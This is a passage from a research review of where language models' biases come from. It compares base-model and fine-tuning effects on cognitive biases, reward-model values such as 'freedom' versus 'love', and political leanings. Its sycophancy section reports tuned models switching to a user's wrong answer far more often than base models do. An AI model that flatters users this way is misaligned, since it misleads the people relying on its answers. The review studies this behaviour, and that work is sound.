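Grouping by starting model gave the best score, but all of the scores were low. Two models with the same starting model were on average only 11% closer together than two with different ones. A clustering algorithm that was given no information about how the models were made found no better grouping, also reaching 0.104. On the 6,000 scenario scores, its groups matched the two starting models with only two exceptions. Grouping by fine-tuning data also beat chance on those finer scores, so that data had some effect.

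A simpler check is to correlate the published averages for each combination across the 32 biases. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 and OLMo tuned on Flan correlate at about 0.49, and the two versions of T5 at 0.33. Pairs that share only their data correlate at 0.37 for Tulu-2 and 0.21 for Flan. Pairs that share neither correlate at 0.28 and 0.23. Sharing a starting model again goes with a higher correlation than sharing data, but the difference is small, and the OLMo figure depends on a single bias. Both versions of OLMo scored about 0.5 on the framing effect, the tendency to answer differently when the same facts are worded differently. Without that bias, their correlation falls to 0.29, below the 0.35 for the pair that shares Tulu-2. All these correlations are far below the near-perfect ones that Sivakumar and colleagues found for gender and occupation.

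### Did the opposite signs survive?

The certainty effect and belief bias offer a more direct test, since the original tuned models had scores of opposite sign on each. The table gives the score for each seed.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, base model | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| OLMo, original tuned model | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| OLMo on Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, +0.16 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 |
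| OLMo on Flan (swapped) | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5, base model | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| T5, original tuned model | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| T5 on Flan | +0.25, −0.01, +0.11 | +0.09, +0.11, +0.11 |
| T5 on Tulu-2 (swapped) | −0.07, +0.12, +0.16 | +0.09, +0.10, +0.06 |

On belief bias, all 12 models' scores had the same sign as the score of their starting model's original tuned version, which is the clearest evidence in the experiment that the starting model matters. The size of the bias was less stable. T5 scored about 0.1 with either dataset, compared with 0.50 for Google's tuned version.

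The certainty effect kept its sign in only four of six models on each side. Chance alone would produce at least eight matches out of twelve about one time in five. OLMo's average effect was zero even when it was trained on its own original data, so the failure isn't specific to the swap.

The base models' belief scores were close to zero, so testing them would not have predicted which way the tuned models would lean. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent" bias, a tendency that pretraining creates and fine-tuning makes visible. This explanation fits the belief scores, but it means a researcher can't assume a custom model is safe just because its base model passed the test.

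### Variation between seeds

Changing only the random seed could reverse a bias. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. The three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and +0.67 on in-group bias, the favouring of one's own group members. Exam scores within each set of three models were within about a percentage point of each other, so they did not reflect these differences in bias.

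The variation across seeds was large relative to the biases themselves, though Itzhak and colleagues call it moderate. The standard deviation across seeds averaged about 0.10 for OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 fine-tuned on Flan. After averaging each bias across seeds, the mean absolute bias was about 0.11 for OLMo and 0.09 for T5.

Averaging helped somewhat. The mean scores over three seeds correlated with those of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A majority vote among the seeds gave the same direction as the original (positive, negative or neutral) for 63% of biases in OLMo and 60% in T5. Since a model retrained on its own data correlates with the original at only 0.5 or 0.6, a model trained on different data cannot be expected to do much better, even if it inherits all its biases from the starting model. The noise may therefore be hiding a stronger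 influence of the starting model. Because of this noise, three seeds are also too few to determine the source of most individual biases.

### What the experiment can establish

OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as pretraining data. One part of T5 reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer, while OLMo processes text from left to right, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites the swap as evidence that models inherit cognitive biases from human errors in their pretraining text, but it also lists left-to-right processing as a separate cause of biases about order. The swap doesn't separate these causes. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to remove the biases by cleaning the pretraining text, but it hardly matters to someone fine-tuning OLMo, because the custom model inherits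 both the weights and the design.

A replication with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B partly addresses this objection, because those models have similar designs. Itzhak and colleagues tested six versions that other groups had fully fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. On the scenario scores, grouping by starting model gave a silhouette of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by data and −0.001 for random grouping. The agreement with the main experiment is encouraging, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten.

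The datasets also overlap. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists about 326,000 examples in Tulu-2, including about 100,000 from Flan and about 114,000 from ShareGPT. So in both experiments, roughly a third of Tulu-2 came from the dataset it was supposed to contrast with. This may make the fine-tuning data look less influential than it is.

Most importantly for custom models, all three are general-purpose instruction-following datasets, while a research dataset is often narrow and repeats one kind of judgement thousands of times. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model got better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers on chat messages were reversed. A small, consistent set of labels can therefore change the direction of a model's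 judgements, as narrow data can also do with political opinions. The swap gives no reason to expect a bias to survive training on examples directly relevant to it.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to newer models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave 30 tests from the same benchmark to seven more recent models. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Framing reliably went in the opposite direction, although it had averaged 0.41 in the 20 older models. This reversal needs checking, because Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, the reverse of the original formula, and reports using the benchmark's values of k as supplied. The sign doesn't affect the size of the biases, which longer reasoning did not reliably reduce.

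### Evidence from sycophancy

In studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence, fine-tuning plays a larger role. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly and added a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. Four of five base models rarely switched to the wrong answer, while their tuned versions often did. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, the rate of switching rose from 5.3% to 57.7% with instruction tuning.

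Some of that contrast may come from the test. Gupta and colleagues gave both versions identical prompts, but a base model has no settled convention that "I" means the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reworded the opinion for this reason and found that base Llama-3.1-8B already had the components that carry a stated opinion into the answer. The ten strongest early components had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after tuning. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the same base model switched only 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for its tuned version.

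*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved stages of training. Each model was given a short moral story, a first verdict written as if it were the model's own, and a user's objection to that verdict. In most lineages the model already gave in before post-training, but which questions it gave in on depended on its own later training. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, using the model's own preference-tuning stage as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting those questions, while using a sibling model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%.

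This can be consistent with the swap result, even though it looks like the opposite. The starting model may influence which kinds of bias are strong, while later training may determine which questions trigger them. In the swap, the starting model mattered more than the data, but the gap was smaller for individual scenarios than for whole biases.

Huang and Cai's results also suggest that a bias "from pretraining" could come from the same sort of data as instruction tuning. OLMo-3 7B's tendency to give in rose sharply late in pretraining, when the developers added instruction data to the mix.

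### Debiasing weights that work on the tuned model

Social stereotypes allow a different test, which uses the weights directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained a LoRA correction that makes a base model less stereotyped, then added it to the instruction-tuned version of that model without further training. In the earlier LoRA notation, they learned γAB on the base weights W and added it to the tuned weights W′, giving W′ + γAB.

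The training data for the correction were sentence pairs from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. Training lowered the probability of the stereotypical sentences and raised that of the anti-stereotypical ones, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on unrelated text. If the model began to favour the anti-stereotypes for one type of bias, the program swapped the two sets of sentences for that type. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal.

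| | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.19 | 67.69 |
| Base model with its correction | 49.92 | 51.71 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 65.23 | 66.04 |
| Instruction-tuned model with the base model's correction | 53.61 | 50.75 |
| Instruction-tuned model with a correction of its own | 49.18 | 48.42 |

The borrowed correction removed most of the measured bias in Mistral and nearly all of it in Llama, and scores on other language tasks hardly changed. Instruction tuning had also left the original bias nearly unchanged. These results are good evidence that the tuned models still process this kind of stereotype much as their base models do.

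Liu and colleagues go further and say that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify such biases. Their experiment doesn't show that, because both tuned models had received general instruction training, which wasn't designed to change stereotypes. They also suggest that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base would be essentially unbiased, but they did not test this, because they applied the correction after tuning rather than before. There is reason to doubt it, since Steed and colleagues' classifier started from random weights and still picked up occupational bias from the fine-tuning data alone.

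## Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Variation between training runs obscured much of the swap experiment's result. Reward models allow a sharper test of the same question because researchers can train them from two different starting models on the same preference data. A reward model outputs a single number for each answer, so researchers can score thousands of possible answers with both models and compare the rankings.

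### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how good the answer is. In preference tuning it stands in for human raters, who could never judge every answer that a model writes during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to build one. Developers take an existing language model, often an instruction-tuned one, and add a layer that outputs one number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which answer a person preferred. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

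exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of 1.1 points, for example, corresponds to a 75% chance. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the raw scores of two reward models aren't comparable, although their rankings are.

The training objective of such a model refers only to people's choices, and the new layer starts from random numbers, so one might expect the model to reflect only the ratings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes reward models as proxies for human preference, but questions how good the proxies are.

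A reward model can inherit the starting model's biases because the new layer computes its score from that model's internal states. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) froze a small Gemma model and trained only a scoring network on top of it. The resulting reward model predicted 63.8% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 72.1% when they trained the whole model and 50% for guessing. So the starting model supplies a good part of what a reward model uses. Preference data also covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers. If no rater compared "freedom" with "love", the scores of those two words depend heavily on how the starting model represents them.

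### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues asked ten public reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had used the same preference data to train two of the models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based model to "freedom." The contrast is mild, since "LOVE" came fourth in the Llama-based model, only 0.11 points behind "freedom."

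Some words for minority groups scored very low in both models. In the Llama-based one, "homosexuals" ranked second to last. Christian and colleagues suspect that the cause is the preference data, where such words may appear mostly in rejected answers. The bias would then come from the training data, much like the one in Steed and colleagues' toxicity classifier. But shared preference data can't explain why one model ranked "LOVE" first and the other "freedom".

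A single question is weak evidence, so in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models on 54 versions of it. They asked for the best thing in half of the versions and the worst thing in the other half. They scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text, rather than the whole vocabulary. They used 263 words from the first dictionary, which covers *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and *communion*, relationships with other people ("love", "family", "friendship").

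On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed, as one would expect if the ranks reflect values and not just word familiarity. The gap between the two averages was 0.40 to 0.43 times the typical spread (a measure called Cohen's d). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

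Llama-based reward models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

The second dictionary covers five moral concerns and gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both questions, which looks more like a general tendency to give those words high scores than like respect for authority. The earlier study by Christian and colleagues found a similar tendency in eight of ten reward models,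 which scored common words higher than rare ones on the worst-thing question, even after an adjustment for how positive or negative the words were.

The ten models also differ in size and in the data and methods their developers used. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. We would therefore need further evidence to show that the difference in bias comes from the starting model.

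### The difference before reward training

If the reward models inherited the difference, their starting models should have it too. Christian and colleagues checked the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. These models don't produce reward scores, so the researchers took 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by how likely each model was to give them as an answer. The same split appeared, and it again reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The base models also showed the split, so it was present before either company did any instruction or preference tuning.

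They also looked for the largest differences between the two chat models across all 85,517 tokens that the vocabularies share. The obvious measure is log q − log p, where p is a token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. But a piece of stray code with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ would score 6.9 on that measure, even though neither model would ever write it, while a word that went from 20% to 60% would score only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by the token's average probability:

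½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The word now scores 0.44, and the stray code scores almost nothing. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first among all the tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only the two asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of chat models, drawn from Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

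These results show that the difference began before post-training, but they don't identify what in pretraining caused it. Llama and Gemma differ in design and vocabulary as well as in training text, so any of these could be the cause. The swap experiment had the same problem with OLMo and T5.

### What reward tuning does to an existing preference

Laboratories use reward models to tune other models, and the starting model has an influence there too. The usual objective is to maximise

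average reward − (1/β) × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the tuned model gives. A large β means a weak penalty for moving. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the inverse, so in their notation a large β means a strong penalty.)

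This problem has an exact solution. As a short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, setting the derivative to zero for each answer y makes the log of the new probability equal to the log of the old one, plus β times the reward, plus a constant. Therefore

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(β × reward of y) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers Z cancels out:

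new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

Suppose two starting models only ever answer "Freedom" or "Love". One answers "Freedom" three times as often as "Love", and the other does the opposite. Both are then tuned with the same reward model, and β times the difference in reward is 0.69, which doubles the odds. The table shows this case and two others, with the percentage of "Freedom" answers in brackets.

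| | First model, Freedom : Love | Second model, Freedom : Love | Ratio between the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3 : 1 (75%) | 1 : 3 (25%) | 9 |
| Same reward, doubles the odds | 6 : 1 (86%) | 2 : 3 (40%) | 9 |
| Same reward, multiplies the odds by 1,000 | 3,000 : 1 (99.97%) | 1,000 : 3 (99.7%) | 9 |
| Different rewards, one doubles and one halves the odds | 6 : 1 (86%) | 1 : 6 (14%) | 36 |

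In the second row, both models have moved towards "Freedom", but the gap between them is still ninefold. The second model still answers "Love" more often than not, although the reward model prefers "Freedom". The last row shows what could happen if each laboratory built its reward model from its own starting model. The inherited preference would then enter twice, once through the old odds and once through the reward. Christian and colleagues use this point to argue that the penalty is not the only way a starting model's bias gets through.

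The ninefold gap persists only if both models have the same reward and the same β, and training reaches the exact solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, as only an approximate way of solving the problem. A strong reward can also make the gap irrelevant, as in the third row, where both models say "Freedom" practically every time. Without a penalty, the formula doesn't apply, and according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising reward alone pushes a model towards a few outputs. Under the formula, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

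Real starting odds can be far more lopsided than 3 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) compared pairs of full-length answers and found that Llama-2-7B often gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may be part of the reason, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. When the odds are this lopsided, a moderate reward does little to change which answer is more likely.

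An experiment by Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, mostly fits this picture. They tuned a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.1 chat model on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods: PPO with a single shared reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues' method, which uses the preference pairs directly but has the same exact solution. The tuned models then chose what to say to someone whose cake, for instance, deserved one star out of five. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

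Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did with every dataset and method. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The two models' overall profiles did not converge, although PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about the same value for how much the speaker wants to *appear* informative rather than kind.

### How much preference data it takes

The formula describes a model tuned with a reward. Training the reward model itself normally involves no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so in principle enough preference data could erase an inherited difference. To test how much data that takes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same data and settings for both (LoRA at rank 32, two passes through the data and 16 pairs per step).

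In the main run, on about 77,000 pairs from a collection called Skywork, the researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary on the "greatest thing" question. The gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, then levelled off without closing. Changes in individual words were consistent with each model losing some of what it had inherited. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose while "accuracy" and "decision" fell.

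The gap may have levelled off only because repeating the same pairs added little, so the remaining difference is not necessarily permanent. Training covers about 64,000 pairs in 4,000 steps, so the plateau began shortly before the second pass through the data. The other runs support this reading, because the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew. Those runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. The choice of collection made little difference.

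That figure is a rough guide because it comes from one pair of small starting models, with one trained model for each amount of data. LoRA also tends to keep a model closer to its starting point, as Biderman and colleagues found for abilities, so full fine-tuning might need fewer pairs. Still, a researcher who collects a few thousand ratings for a study should expect most of an inherited difference like this one to remain.

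Training on about 100,000 pairs does not always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-3B in the same way and found an even stronger preference for communion than Gemma's. During the Skywork run, the gap between Qwen and the Llama and Gemma models did not narrow and may have widened.

The other result concerns reward models that Yang and colleagues had released, one built on Llama and one on Gemma. These had a striking gap even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues had added a regulariser, an extra term that limits how far the internal states drift. They kept the layer that predicts the next token and minimised

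(1 − α) × error on the preference pairs + α × error on generating text

so that the internal states stayed useful for writing. Yang and colleagues had a good reason for this. With 400,000 training pairs, it raised accuracy on one set of unfamiliar comparisons from 73.4% to 79.8%. But a method that preserves what the starting model learned could easily preserve its biases too. Christian and colleagues call this conceivable and leave it there, because nobody trained matching models on the same 630,000 pairs without the regulariser.

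Three of the ten public reward models came from this project, including the pair that ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" first. The best-known example of the difference may therefore overstate how much an ordinary reward model inherits. The evidence from the starting models and from the controlled runs doesn't have this problem.

### One-word answers and two kinds of value

Scoring single words lets researchers check every possible answer instead of a sample. But people mostly use reward models to judge whole paragraphs, and preference data consists mostly of comparisons between answers of that length. A one-word reply to a question about the greatest thing ever is unusual input, and the starting model probably matters most where the preference data has the fewest similar examples, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues used a search program to assemble high-scoring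 answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but those strings are also unlike normal writing.

Neither study tuned a chat model with these reward models and then measured its values. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on chat models from the highest-scoring words. This inference is reasonable given the formula, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The estimate of 100,000 pairs applies only to agency and communion. Other inherited differences might disappear sooner or last longer, depending on how often the preference data covers them. A reward model could stay biased on a subject that raters never encountered, however large the dataset is.

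Comparing Llama with Gemma also can't detect a bias that the two share, and some leanings seem to be common to many reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven older reward models questions from American opinion surveys and compared their preferred answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but ordering the groups by agreement gave fairly similar results across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. All seven tended to agree best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The study doesn't show whether that leaning came from pretraining or from the preference data. If it came from pretraining text that most starting models share, two reward models could agree perfectly and both still have it.

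## Political opinions after fine-tuning on narrow or neutral data

Most chat models score left of centre on political tests. Fine-tuning often moves these scores, even when the new data has nothing to do with politics, and the new scores can be hard to predict. A researcher who fine-tunes a chat model on court records or interview transcripts therefore cannot rely on the model keeping its original leaning, or on balanced data removing it.

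### Where chat models stand

Researchers most often measure models' political opinions with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement is that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports results for six chat models, with each answer scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right). All six leaned left, from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were near the left end of that range. In the role-play test by Khetan and Khetan, xAI's Grok was the only model that did not lean left. It averaged −7.81, slightly right of centre on that test's scale, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not distinguishable from zero.

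Models that give left-leaning answers on a questionnaire don't necessarily make left-leaning decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared how models answered Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties, with how they voted on real Swiss referenda. On Smartvote, the models agreed less with parties further to the right (an average correlation of −0.77). On the referenda, they agreed most with two centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a left or right position.

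The scores also depend on how the researcher asks. In Barmettler's test, Mistral's model gave consistent answers across languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. The six models in the audit study moved right when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, and those that started furthest left moved the most. This may mean the models were adapting to their audience, as the paper argues, but a model that starts further left also has more room to move right. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tried ten wordings of the instruction, such as "Choose one of the following options" and "State your opinion on the following proposition", and found that the wording significantly changed the economic scores of all four models tested.

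A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places the larger instruction-tuned models mostly in the libertarian left of the compass. Its test varies the answer format so that a model that answers in a fixed pattern, regardless of the statements, scores near the centre. A central score may therefore reflect moderate opinions or answers that don't depend on the statements.

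### The same stances in the training data

The leaning resembles that of the text the models learned from. Ceron and colleagues, who found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset they sampled, also compared the stances in those documents with the stances of the models trained on them. They covered eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. For each issue, they took the number of documents in favour, S, and the number against, O, and calculated

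(S − O) / (S + O)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against would give 0.5. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, 30 times each, because a single wording would have been unreliable.

Across seven model-dataset pairs, the average correlation was 0.88. But each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the weakest, 0.66 for an older model called Pythia, could be due to chance. The pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's stances would probably match another model's pretraining data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues don't claim that the data caused the stances, and a correlation could hardly show that when the datasets are so similar.

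The pattern was already present in Olmo 3 before instruction tuning. Its base model's stances correlated with its pretraining data at about 0.91, and later training mostly changed how strong the stances were. An earlier study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), seemed to show the opposite, but Rozado called its base-model results inconclusive. Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models leaned left, while the base models scored near the centre, about where random answers would put them. However, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid. Ceron and colleagues had thousands of answers per statement, so they were more likely to detect a weak leaning among confused answers.

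### Which stage of training sets a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report in *Value Drifts* that chat models get their opinions, or at least their way of expressing them, largely from instruction tuning. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, to test copies saved throughout training. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

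They defined two measures. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the average probability of a stance between two points in training:

probability at the end − probability at the start

*Drift time* is the fraction of training steps that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. If a run has 1,000 steps and the neutral share nearly peaks at step 90, the drift time is 0.09.

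When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the first model became neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the WildChat answers, often avoided taking sides. If so, the model's neutrality was a bias carried over from GPT-3.5.

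Preference tuning on two popular datasets changed stances much less. Across three tuning methods, most changes in the probability of Llama taking a given stance on abortion, immigration or climate change were 0.13 or smaller, though one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to a small *value gap*, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers often differ in style but take the same side. Comparing them therefore teaches the model little about which side to take.

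To test this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, raised Llama's support for immigration by 0.53, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO's shifts were smaller when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was larger. Changing the model's opinions therefore requires both a value gap between the preferred and rejected answers and a training method that lets the model move away from its starting point.

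### Why Olmo 3 showed a different pattern

A separate study of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version used nearly 44,000 requests, each of which set two values from a list of 265 against each other. The researchers ranked the values by how strongly the model's answers favoured them. Instruction tuning and preference tuning both changed the ranking greatly, while the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed it little. Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness, rose during instruction tuning and fell again during preference tuning.

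These results are compatible with those of Bhatia and colleagues, partly because the two studies measured different things. In the Olmo test, the answer that best expresses a safety value is often a refusal. If a model starts refusing less, many safety values fall together, even if what it writes about immigration hasn't changed. A ranking also shows only how values compare with each other, so it can change considerably even if no single probability changes much.

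The data differed too. Olmo 3's instruction data included examples made to teach safe behaviour. The preferred and rejected answers in its preference pairs also seem to have differed in willingness to comply, because when the researchers swapped them in a smaller set of pairs, the values associated with refusal rose instead. A value gap can therefore explain both a large change in Olmo and a small one in Llama. Researchers choosing a preference dataset should check whether the preferred and rejected answers differ on the bias in question, not just whether they concern politics.

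### Neutral datasets that moved the scores

Changing a model's politics on purpose is not difficult. As part of the 2024 study, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo into LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, each on more than 30,000 pieces of text from partisan magazines, books and machine-written answers. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on writing meant to reconcile the two sides. The test scores moved as intended. Most researchers aren't trying to change a model's politics, so the effects of fine-tuning for other purposes are more relevant to them.

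Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families, on eight datasets, with one political dataset and one neutral control for each of four tasks. They used LoRA at rank 16 and compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model on the Political Compass Test, whose economic and social scores run from −10 to 10. The table shows how far the economic score moved for two of the models, ignoring direction.

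| Task | Neutral data | Political data | Llama 3, neutral / political | Gemma 3, neutral / political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles | 0.45 / 2.43 | 0.01 / 1.49 |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news | 0.53 / 0.96 | 0.59 / 0.79 |
| Conversation | General chat | Political conversations | 2.17 / 0.07 | 0.69 / 0.43 |
| Question answering | Mathematics | Political questions | 3.20 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 2.37 |

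Fine-tuning on neutral data produced a statistically significant political shift in 26 of 32 comparisons, and fine-tuning on political data did so in 24. The average shifts were also similar in size. Excluding Mistral on question answering, the economic score moved by about 1.3 points with neutral data and 1.2 with political data. In some cases neutral data had the larger effect. Mathematics problems moved Llama's economic score eight times as far as political questions did, and summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's by 4.28 points, almost twice as far as political news did.

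The choice of dataset affected the models' political scores, although Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference. Their conclusion holds for how often the scores moved and how far they moved on average, but the Llama model trained on mathematics and the one trained on political questions ended up 2.8 points apart on the economic scale. A researcher therefore can't tell from a dataset's subject whether training on it will change a model's political scores.

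The shifts may reflect less coherent answers rather than changed opinions. Random answers give a score near the centre, so a left-leaning model that starts answering less coherently should drift towards the middle, whatever its training data. All eight datasets moved Llama's economic score in the same direction, which is consistent with this explanation. Some of the fine-tuned models also failed to answer some of the statements, which is one sign of lost coherence, and Kamal and colleagues discarded 187 of 2,880 planned tests. They did check that most of the models improved at their own tasks, but a model that gets better at summarising papers can still get worse at answering a quiz.

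Kamal and colleagues also relied on one training run for each combination. They justified this by pointing to three runs on the scientific papers that gave similar results, but they compared scores for summary quality, not for politics. They doubt that the test is valid for language models, since a person's politics would not change after reading mathematical formulae.

### Economics lessons

Lost coherence is much less likely to explain the results of Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions and had a model answer each one with a right-wing slant, with a left-wing slant and in a balanced way. A right-wing answer about taxes, for instance, stresses that they discourage investment, while a left-wing one stresses that wealth is concentrated at the top. The answers were dry and defensible, and they passed OpenAI's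 moderation checks. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers and asked the resulting models about other subjects, such as criminal justice, health and history before 1900.

A judge model scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The first row of the table shows the average change from GPT-4.1 across ten subjects. For the second row, the researchers rewrote the same answers in the friendly style of a chat assistant. The third row comes from a separate set of 62 practical questions about business and finance.

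| Training answers | Right-wing slant | Left-wing slant | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic style | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Chat assistant style | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Business and finance | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.01 |

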